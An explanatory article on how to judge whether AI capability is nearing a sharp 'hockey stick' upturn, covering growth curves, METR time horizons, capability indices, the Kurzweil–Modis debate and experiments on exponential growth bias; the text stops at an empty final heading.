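# Is a sharp upturn in AI capability near? How people judge where present systems sit on the "hockey stick" curve

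## The hockey stick claim and the terms needed to test it

A hockey stick graph, named for the outline of an ice hockey stick, stays almost flat for a long stretch, turns within a short span and then climbs steeply. Writers on economics and marketing have used the term for decades, sometimes mockingly, because hopeful sales plans tend to show the upturn starting soon. Climate scientists also use it for a graph of global temperature over the last thousand years.

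People who apply the hockey stick image to artificial intelligence (AI) make a claim about position as well as shape. They say that AI capability has so far followed the flat part of the curve and that today's systems sit just before the bend. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), an essay on the blog Wait But Why, includes a drawing of a figure standing just before the steep rise. Urban adds that a person on a time graph cannot see what lies to the right, so the figure can see only the flat past.

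That makes the claim hard to test. A person just before a bend has seen the same past as a person on a line that will stay flat for another century, and neither can tell which position they are in from how ordinary the present feels. Evidence has to come from measurements of how fast capability grows, signs that the growth rate is changing, or a cause that would make it change.

Another version of the hockey stick has many bends instead of one. Mail & Guardian's *The non-linear reality of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, describes "quiet plateaus followed by discontinuities". It bases this on abilities that small systems lack and larger ones suddenly show, and on the world's AI computing capacity, which it says doubles every seven months. But steady doubling is smooth growth without plateaus, so it cannot by itself show that AI moves in jumps.

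### Growth and how charts show it

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, then stays constant. Suppose an AI model can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. The model will be able to do four-hour tasks after one year, 16-hour tasks after two and 64-hour tasks after three. The first year adds three hours and the third adds 48, though the doubling time never changes. If the length instead grew by one hour every six months, it would reach only seven hours after three years. Safe Enough's *The second half of the chessboard* applies to AI an old puzzle in which doubling the number one 64 times gives more than 18 quintillion, although the first ten numbers in the series go no higher than 512.

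On a chart with an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the three-year example looks like a hockey stick, and the last year alone accounts for three quarters of the height. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from one hour to two takes as much room as the step from 32 to 64, and the same numbers form a straight line. The apparent bend in an exponential curve therefore comes from the chart's scale. A real change of pace changes the slope on a logarithmic chart. The line curves upward if the doubling time is shrinking and flattens if it is getting longer.

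### What the measures of capability are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares older benchmarks to standardised exams, in which companies tested their models on mathematics problems, legal questions and texts to summarise. Such a benchmark stops being useful at saturation, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A flat line at the top of a chart of these scores reflects the test's limit and doesn't show whether the models are still improving.

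METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with a longer range, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may need minutes, or much longer. A time horizon has to be reported with its success rate, because the same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%. Investors and researchers search METR's chart of these values more closely than any other for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up.

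A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than 40 benchmarks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*), and the AI company Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Index points are not percentages and have no everyday meaning, but the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, passes on a rule of thumb for converting them. Among the models that METR tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule holds, an index that gains 15 points every year corresponds to three doublings a year, or one every four months. Analysts who call the trend in the index "linear" are therefore describing what would be exponential growth in task length.

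Human-level AI is the loosest of the terms. It generally means machines that match people at most work, and many writers say artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, a higher bar than matching them. Forecasters often prefer narrower milestones, such as the two in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second, a "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

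Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that people who argue about dates are often talking about different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several, including when a system with given abilities exists, when it has some effect in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. These events could be years apart or very close together, so a date is of little use unless the milestone is specified.

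### Four readings of the present position

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, believes that the bend is still ahead but near. He, Lifland and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They expect the steep part to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs. Both supporters and critics call the result an "intelligence explosion" or a "fast takeoff". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, also expects very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz's account of his recent talks.

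Another reading is that capability is growing at a steady exponential rate, with no bend, and that people sense a sudden turn because they are living through the growth. Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, writes that people "keep experiencing a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". He only partly fits this reading, because he says in the same essay that several measures are rising faster than exponentially. Scott Alexander is also close to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he grants that every exponential eventually levels off but denies that this is any reason to expect AI growth to level off now.

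Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates the acceleration to around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judges that progress inside one company, Anthropic, has more recently sped up to very roughly twice its earlier rate.

The last reading combines two independent doubts. The first is that growth will slow. An S-curve grows exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, so its early part can look just like an exponential that never ends. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a milder slowdown. Its author thinks the pace did increase but will probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. The second doubt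 is about whether the measurements are accurate. Naam accepts that AI has become impressive but argues that the best-known charts badly overstate what it can do in real work and how fast that is improving.

These readings overlap more than one would expect from the arguments between the people who hold them. METR's finding of a faster pace is the main reason Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the bend soon, so they see the step up as the beginning of the steep part. Someone else could accept the same step and expect the new rate to stay constant. The reading also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at publicly released models can argue that, apart from one jump, the rate has not changed. He thinks this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders know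 only what Anthropic allows METR to publish about those models.

### Level, rate and change of rate

People arguing about the hockey stick often confuse how high AI capability is, how fast it is rising, and whether that rate is increasing. Suppose an index has a level of 150 points. If it gained 15 points over the past year, its rate is 15 points a year, and if it gains 30 in the next year, the rate has doubled. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, uses the same invented increase from 15 to 30 to explain METR's finding to French readers, and advises anyone who encounters the claim "twice as fast" to ask what has doubled. METR's finding is that the speed at which test scores rise has doubled. METR does not claim that the models are twice as capable, and the figure does not show how much time each team saves or when the next model will be released.

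The word "accelerating" is ambiguous. In the example of task length that doubles every six months, each year adds more hours than the year before. That is acceleration in everyday speech, even though the growth factor and the doubling time stay constant. Mollick uses this everyday sense when he writes that on an exponential each change over a fixed window is larger than the last. The dispute over a change of pace is about the growth factor, so a person can truthfully say that AI is gaining more every year and still hold that its growth factor has not changed.

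A chart can also hide a changing growth rate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, plotted the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he observes that the line looks close to straight, which would mean steady exponential growth, but that the growth factor he calculates for each year is higher than the last. Small changes in slope are hard to judge by eye, and whether growth seems to be accelerating can depend entirely on a few recent points.

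These readings disagree about different things. Kokotajlo expects the rate to keep rising. Epoch AI says that it has risen, which is compatible with a constant rate from now on. Naam first questions the level, because if the charts misstate what AI can do today, a rate calculated from them may also be wrong. Evidence against a bend would not by itself show that human-level AI is far off, since Lifland and colleagues reach a date of the end of 2027 even with a simple projection in which the recent pace continues.

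### Why planners need the answer

Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in dates. The earlier model, which starts at one hour and needs six months for its first doubling, must double ten times to reach 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time human work. With a constant doubling time, that takes 60 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes only 39 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes about 96. Yet all three versions reach four hours, the second doubling, within about five weeks of one another, so an observer with a year of data and ordinary measurement error could not tell them apart.

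Mowshowitz argues that a plan is not good if it would take too long in a very fast 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback. Ordinary organisations face a smaller version of this problem. According to Mollick, a company that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was planning around AI that could do about two hours' worth of work and made frequent mistakes, but a few months later a single prompt could produce sixteen hours of work or more.

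Investors can underestimate or overestimate future growth. The Mail & Guardian piece warns that valuation models based on linear growth will misprice firms whose speed of development compounds. But companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the upward trend continues, and if it slowed, some of that capacity would not be used as its owners expected.

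The rate of progress matters to governments because it sets how long they have to respond. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and that outsiders find the rate difficult to see because most of the research happens within the companies. Mother Jones, in an article that gives sceptics considerable space, notes that if the people who expect a steep rise soon are right, there is little time left to wait for better evidence.

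People may disagree more about how fast things will change after human-level AI arrives than about when it will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about extreme risks would give a low number, because they think the physical world will change slowly whatever the software can do. Someone who gives a high number has reason to want safeguards in place before 2028, even if they agree on the date with someone who gives a low number.

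## Why an exponential curve has no bend of its own

The idea that technology is nearing a bend owes much to *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. He uses "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book's opening chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes exponential growth as almost imperceptible at first and explosive after the "knee of the curve". Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend "becomes noticeable", and he thought the technology of 2005 was beginning to reach it. A chart in the chapter marks the knee as a point on the rising line.

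Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in that chapter, objected that nobody can define such a point rigorously. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he draws the same exponential four times, changing only the vertical scale. The curve seems to turn at time 70 in the first drawing and at time 7 in the last. An exponential grows by the same percentage over equal intervals, so any stretch of it is an enlarged or reduced copy of any other stretch of the same length.

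### Where the bend appears on a chart

The formula for exponential growth, X(t) = X₀e^(rt), can be used to work out where people will see a bend in the curve. Here X₀ is the starting value, t is time and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, so a doubling time of seven months means r is about 0.099 per month.

Suppose someone draws this curve on a square chart that covers T months, with the last value at the top edge. At d months before the right edge, the curve has reached e^(−rd) of the chart's height, and its slope on the paper is rT × e^(−rd). On a long chart the slope is close to zero at the left edge and steep at the right. A reasonable place to put the bend is where the slope passes 1, which means that the line climbs at 45 degrees. Setting rT × e^(−rd) equal to 1 gives

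d = ln(rT) / r.

The distance from the bend to the end of the chart depends only on the growth rate and the length of the chart, not on the starting value or the calendar date. With a doubling time of seven months, the bend falls about 13 months before the end of a three-year chart, 20 months before the end of a six-year chart and 25 months before the end of a ten-year chart. Someone who redraws the chart every January to show the latest six years will find each time that the curve turned upward about 20 months ago.

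Defining the bend as the point where the curve bends most sharply does not help. That point comes half a doubling time before the 45-degree point and moves with the chart in the same way. The chart's shape also matters, since the 45-degree point comes seven months later on a chart twice as wide as it is tall than on a square one. On a square chart that covers less than about ten months, the curve never gets as steep as 45 degrees, which fits Kurzweil's own remark that an exponential looks like a straight line when people examine only a short piece of it.

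The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an observer at any date in an exponential process would see a singularity just ahead. He reproduces charts by Philip Winston in which progress seems to shoot upward 30 years from the start. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical looks almost flat, and the curve now seems to turn vertical at the new end.

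Kelly's essay also relies on a different type of chart, which Kurzweil read correctly. Kurzweil's book plots major events in biological and technological history with logarithmic scales on both axes and time counted backwards from the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line on this chart and found that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not 40 years off. Kurzweil replied by email that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is an ordinary one, and only after showing that the growth will not run into a limit. Kelly mistakes the line on the double-logarithmic chart for exponential growth. A falling straight line on that chart means that the gaps between events shrink towards nothing at whatever date the chart-maker counts back from. Kelly's error does not affect what he and Winston show with ordinary axes.

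### Kurzweil's reply: a threshold in the consequences

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, grants that mathematically an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but says growth becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform people's lives. His example is the number of nodes, or connected computers, on the internet and its forerunner, the Arpanet. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far larger effects.

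The example supports the claim that equal growth can have unequal consequences. Its numbers are also consistent, since a thousandfold increase in ten years is very close to one doubling a year. But the reply defines the knee by the network's effect on ordinary life, not by the shape of the curve. If a network starts to change ordinary life at a level L, an exponential crosses that level at the time ln(L / X₀) / r. Finding that date requires studying what people do with networks, because L can't be derived from the node counts. A knee defined as the moment when growth becomes noticeable also comes at different dates for different people. The scientists who used the Arpanet noticed its growth about ten doublings before the general public did.

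A threshold of this kind can still be useful for forecasting, because on an exponential even a large error in the level shifts the date fairly little. Someone who sets L ten times too low will predict a date 3.3 doublings too early, which is about 23 months if the doubling time stays at seven months. AI forecasters use the same reasoning when they define a milestone, such as the superhuman AI researcher, and estimate when capability will reach it.

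But the claim is testable only if someone names the level in advance. Kurzweil does this for computer hardware when he estimates that a working simulation of all regions of the human brain would need 10^16 calculations per second, which anyone can compare with a trend in computing. He names no level when he writes that information technology as a whole is "beginning to reach" the knee, so a writer in 1985 or 2025 could have made the same statement with the same support.

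Kurzweil's best-known illustration contains a more physical threshold. In the parable in The Kurzweil Library's chapter, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The danger point depends on the size of the lake, so the lilies' growth curve doesn't show where it is. The lilies also can't double an eighth time, because the lake is full.

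### Curves that do change pace

The table sets the plain exponential beside three curves whose growth rate really changes.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time | Line on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | X₀e^(rt) | Constant, ln 2 / r | Straight |
| Logistic (S-curve) | M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))) | Lengthens as the curve nears its ceiling M | Straight at first, then levelling off |
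| Hyperbolic | X₀ / (1 − t/D)^k | Shrinks towards zero at the date D | Curves upward and becomes vertical at D |
| Exponential with one step | Growth rate r₁ before the date s, r₂ afterwards | Constant, then constant at a shorter value | Two straight pieces that meet at s |

#### Growth towards a ceiling

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes the logistic law, under which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The curve is S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of M, and a is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve almost coincides with the exponential E(t) = M × e^(a(t − t₀)).

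Dividing the logistic curve by this matching exponential gives X/E = 1 − X/M. The shortfall, as a share of the exponential, therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling reached. A process at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the endless exponential, one at 10% is 10% below it, and one at 50% is 50% below it.

This is why researchers cannot determine the ceiling from early data. Suppose a measure of AI capability follows a logistic curve that starts out doubling every seven months and levels off at ten times today's level. Today the measure is 10% below the exponential it followed at the start, a delay of about one month. If the ceiling were a thousand times today's level, the delay would be about seven hours. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between the two cases, and the observer also has to estimate the original exponential from the same few points. Researchers who fit logistic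 curves to AI results run into this problem.

An exponential and an S-curve can be hard to tell apart even in records that span decades. Modis fitted both types of curve to cumulative US oil production since 1859. For the years up to 1951, the exponential fitted about as well as the S-curve, although cumulative production had by then reached around 20% of the ceiling he estimates.

Modis's figures for world population show how much the chosen period matters. In 2006, he got a ceiling of 9 billion people from an S-curve fitted to the twentieth century. In 2012, he got 1.75 trillion from a curve fitted to the years from 0 to 2000. He says the larger number could be off by as much as 75% in either direction, but it is almost 200 times the smaller one.

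Even so, Modis thinks people can use the knee to estimate how far off the ceiling is. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that a trend that seems to be approaching its knee has reached 10% to 13% of its ceiling, so it can grow only seven- to tenfold. He sets the upper limit at 13% because the S-curve and the exponential then differ by 15%, which he considers hard to overlook. (He divides the gap by the S-curve's value, so his percentage is slightly higher than the shortfall worked out above.) He sets the lower limit at 10% because he thinks a process below a tenth of its final size cannot have much effect on society, much as a seedling can be small enough for a rabbit to eat.

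The lower limit assumes what Modis needs to prove. A technology's effect on people depends on what it can do now, however high its ceiling is. His own estimates of the knee also vary, from 3% to 28% of the ceiling across the three historical cases he used in 2006. Some of the ceilings he predicted have already been passed. In the 2012 chapter, he wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, and that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow by less than a factor of eight. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, and transistor counts have grown well over eightfold.

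Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve. In an exchange on Edge, a website where scientists debate ideas, he argues that a new technology takes over when an old one nears its limit, so a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Computing, for example, moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. Modis replies that growth is slow between successive S-curves, and he adds in the 2012 chapter that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. Whether a chain continues depends on whether engineers find a successor in time, which can't be determined from the points already on the chart.

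#### Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the formula has no finite value at month 40. In the table's notation, D is 40 and k is about 6.6.

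The difference from a plain exponential is small at first. After one year the hyperbolic quantity has grown about tenfold, while one with a constant doubling time of four months has grown eightfold. The hyperbolic curve completes its tenth doubling in month 26, and its twentieth doubling takes only about 16 days. The exponential doesn't complete its tenth doubling until month 40. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at month 40 however the chart is drawn. But it has no corner before then, and the bend that people see on an ordinary chart still depends on where the chart ends.

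A small change to the exponential rule is enough to make growth hyperbolic. An exponential grows each month by an amount proportional to its size, X, while the example above grows by an amount proportional to X^1.15. Some models of AI doing AI research include reasons why the exponent might exceed 1, and others include reasons why it might not.

A hyperbolic trend reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has to break before then, because no physical quantity becomes infinite. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that the date was where the equation stopped giving physically possible answers, and that von Foerster used it to warn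 against letting the trend continue and did not expect humanity to end that day.

IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation's predictions were closer to the real population than many demographers' projections. Actual growth fell behind the equation only from about 1993, partly because people were having fewer children. The last part of the curve was unreliable even though the equation had fit 2,000 years of data and then made decent predictions for about three decades.

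Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also has a shrinking doubling time. It becomes extremely steep but never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite. On a logarithmic chart, a double exponential looks like an ordinary exponential, so anyone who sees a bend there can again move it by changing the chart's length. Modis objects that Kurzweil finds the pattern only in measures that divide by price, such as calculations per second per $1,000. These measures combine rising performance with falling cost, and Modis expects both to follow S-curves.

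#### A single step in the growth rate

An exponential can also switch from one constant growth rate to a higher one, perhaps because of a new method or a lasting increase in spending. This is the only curve in the table with a corner of its own. On a logarithmic chart it is two straight lines, and the date where they meet is the same on any scale.

On an ordinary chart, people will look for the corner in the wrong place. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four exactly halfway along a square six-year chart, the curve doubles nine more times before the right edge. When the pace changes, the curve is therefore at 1/512 of the chart's height and looks flat. With the new growth rate, the formula for the visible bend places it about 15 months before the end, or 21 months after the pace changed.

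After growth speeds up, an analyst needs to see several more doublings to tell whether the doubling time shortened once or keeps shortening, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

### How the unit changes the shape

The shape of all these curves depends on what the vertical axis measures, so the same results can look different on different charts. A system might get 90% of its tasks right, then 95% a year later, then 97.5% and then 98.75%. A chart of its accuracy shows progress slowing, because the yearly gain shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.25. But the average number of tasks per failure doubles every year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, so a chart of that number shows exponential growth. Plotting the logarithm of that number gives a straight line.

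The curve's shape depends just as much on the horizontal axis. Modis collected lists of turning points in the history of the universe, from the big bang to the internet, and estimated how much change each one brought. The change seemed to grow exponentially when plotted against the number of the milestone. The same fit becomes hyperbolic when converted to calendar time. It puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. An S-curve fitted to the same data puts the next milestone in 2033. Modis also suspects that there may be no acceleration in the record at all, because people remember recent events better and so list more of them.

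A statement that AI is improving "exponentially" or "linearly" is incomplete until the speaker names the unit, because a smooth curve can bend upward in one unit and not in another. But if the speed of progress jumps on a given day, the curve has a sharp corner that will appear on the same day in any unit that converts smoothly into the first, although the size of the jump may differ. In practice, AI results are noisy and arrive a few models at a time, so analysts find it hard to tell a sharp corner from a gradual curve.

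Units can also make a forecast sound much stronger than its evidence. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extrapolate a trend from 2019–2025 and conclude that AI in 2030 will be about "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They base both figures on METR's data for the length of task that models complete with 80% success, using a fitted doubling time of about seven months. The arithmetic is sound, since a factor of 5,000 is a little over 12 doublings, which would take about seven years, roughly the time from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2030.

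However, the factor of 5,000 applies to the length of the task. If one model could reliably do tasks that take a person one minute, a model with a horizon 5,000 times as long could do tasks that take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. That would greatly change what companies could hand over to it. But few employers would say that a person they trust with a two-week project is 5,000 times more capable than one they trust with one-minute jobs.

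The same article also cites a measure that gives a much smaller number. It scores AI systems across ten areas of human cognition, and GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. By that score, GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4. By task length, the article's two ratios imply that it is 25 times as capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb of about five points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, the forecast for 2030 would be about 61 points above GPT-4. None of these figures is more correct than the others, but only task length has a unit that a manager could check against real work. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

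## Experiments on how people perceive exponential growth

People who watch a quantity grow at a steady exponential rate often report that little happened for a long time and then a great deal happened at once. Psychologists attribute this to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become. If observers of AI share this bias, their sense that progress is slow or has suddenly taken off is weak evidence about the growth rate.

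### Guessing how a series continues

The first published experiment on the bias seems to be a 1975 study by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed participants a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

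A simple formula describes well how people extend an exponential series. If the true series is y = e^(bx), it grows by a factor of e^b at each step. Participants continued it as though the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is the share of the exponent they took into account. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that β is typically below 0.2. People did even worse with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report a β of about 0.20 for series shown as numbers and 0.04 for series shown as graphs.

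Psychologists often describe the error more simply, as extending a series by constant steps. In the pollution example, the last step is 93, and five more steps of that size lead to 613. The formula with a β of 0.2 gives yearly steps that rise from 33 to 73 and lead to about 400. The formula therefore allows for some compounding, but both guesses look nearly flat next to a curve that climbs to 22,000.

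Longer series did not improve people's estimates, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates, but inverting the series did. For example, a planner can describe a growing population as people per square kilometre, which rises, or as land per person, which falls. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people misjudged falling series much less, and about a quarter of those who saw them as numbers gave the mathematically correct continuation.

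### Loans, economic growth and savings

People make the same error with money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) is an observational study based on a 1983 survey of US households. Respondents estimated the total they would repay on $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. For a total of $1,200, the annual rate is about 35%, not 20%, because the buyer pays off part of the loan every month and owes only about half the sum on average. Nearly all respondents gave too low a rate. Those who were further off also borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households, though this correlation doesn't prove that the misjudgement caused the debt.

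Econlib (2009) describes a study of economic growth in which participants estimated the total increase after 25 years of growth at 5%. The correct answer was 238.64%, whereas adding 5% of the starting value 25 times gives only 125%. Around 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and double the correct figure. Experts underestimated less than laypeople but still showed the bias.

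The most direct evidence that people expect growth in constant steps comes from research on retirement saving. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, so they greatly underestimated what they would have at retirement.

### Why steady growth feels flat and then sudden

Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and an observer always expects next year's gain to equal last year's. At 4, the observer expects 6 and gets 8, and at 16, the observer expects 24 and gets 32. Each forecast is 25% below the outcome, but the absolute shortfall doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If the observer overlooks any shortfall below 5, the first few years will seem to go as expected and the last will seem like a jump.

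People who check on exponential growth less often are more surprised by it. If a quantity doubles every year, someone who sees it go from 2 to 4 and expects it to keep gaining 2 a year will expect 14 five years later and find 128. They may well conclude that the growth rate changed while they were away, although it stayed the same.

This is how a steady exponential could produce the shocks that Mollick describes in AI. An observer who expects growth in constant steps would be surprised by either a steady exponential or a real change of pace, so people can't tell the two apart by surprise alone.

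### What correcting the error changed

The coronavirus pandemic let psychologists test the bias on something participants cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They saw past growth as closer to linear than it was, the same error people make when predicting future growth. Conservatives made this error more than liberals.

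In the second study, half of the participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a constant pace and that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the real curve than the other half's, but were still too low.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Cases would double five times in that period, multiplying the starting number by 32. One group went straight to the final estimate, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. Both groups had the same facts, so the first group went wrong in working out what they implied. Someone who reads that AI task lengths double every few months could make the same mistake even if they remember the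 figure correctly.

In both studies, participants who had received help also supported social distancing more. Lammers and colleagues report that these differences were statistically significant (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024) but not how large they were. They suspect that constant news about the virus had made people more receptive than in earlier experiments, which had found the bias very hard to correct.

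The way growth is described also affects how well people estimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 university students in Switzerland questions about exponential growth, giving one group a doubling time and the other a percentage rate. The students given doubling times underestimated growth much less, which supports METR's practice of reporting a doubling time.

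### The same epidemic on two kinds of chart

A logarithmic chart turns an exponential curve into a straight line. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested whether this helps people understand growth. In April 2020, they showed total US coronavirus deaths to 2,074 US residents, 987 of whom saw them on an ordinary (linear) scale and 1,087 on a logarithmic one. Participants said in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had risen more, answered a similar question about an invented infection, and predicted total deaths one week ahead. The shares in the table are calculated from the study's regression results.

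| Outcome | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, real deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Right answer, invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate prediction | 41% | 30% |
| Unreasonable prediction | 53% | 64% |

A prediction counted as accurate if it fell between about 49,200 and 62,600 deaths, the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast. It counted as unreasonable if it fell outside the 99% range. The actual number was 54,256. More than half of the people shown the easier chart still made an unreasonable prediction.

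Romano and colleagues conclude that the media should use linear charts by default, but a 2021 experiment with 122 participants supports using logarithmic ones. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, logarithmic charts brought predictions close to the target at growth rates of around 31%, whatever the range of the vertical axis.

The two experiments set people different tasks. The growth in the 2021 experiment was exponential, so on a logarithmic chart participants only had to continue a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. Romano's participants had to compare numbers of deaths, which on a logarithmic chart requires reading the axis, because the line can flatten while the count rises by more than before.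 The epidemic was also slowing by then, so a straight extension of the earlier line would have gone too high. The group with the logarithmic chart did predict more deaths than the other group.

It is less clear that the scale changes what people want done. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer. But that difference appears only after adjusting statistically for participants' other answers, including those to the chart questions, which the scale had affected. Without the adjustment, the gap is about two days and could easily be chance. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi, Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no effect of scale among Canadians.

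Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls METR's chart of time horizons remarkable mainly because it has a logarithmic axis. A reader who extends the chart's straight line by eye is forecasting exponential growth, perhaps without noticing. On such a chart, underestimating growth is less of a danger than extending the line past a point where growth slows. Readers may also misjudge the amounts, as Romano's participants did.

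### Schrittwieser's argument about AI

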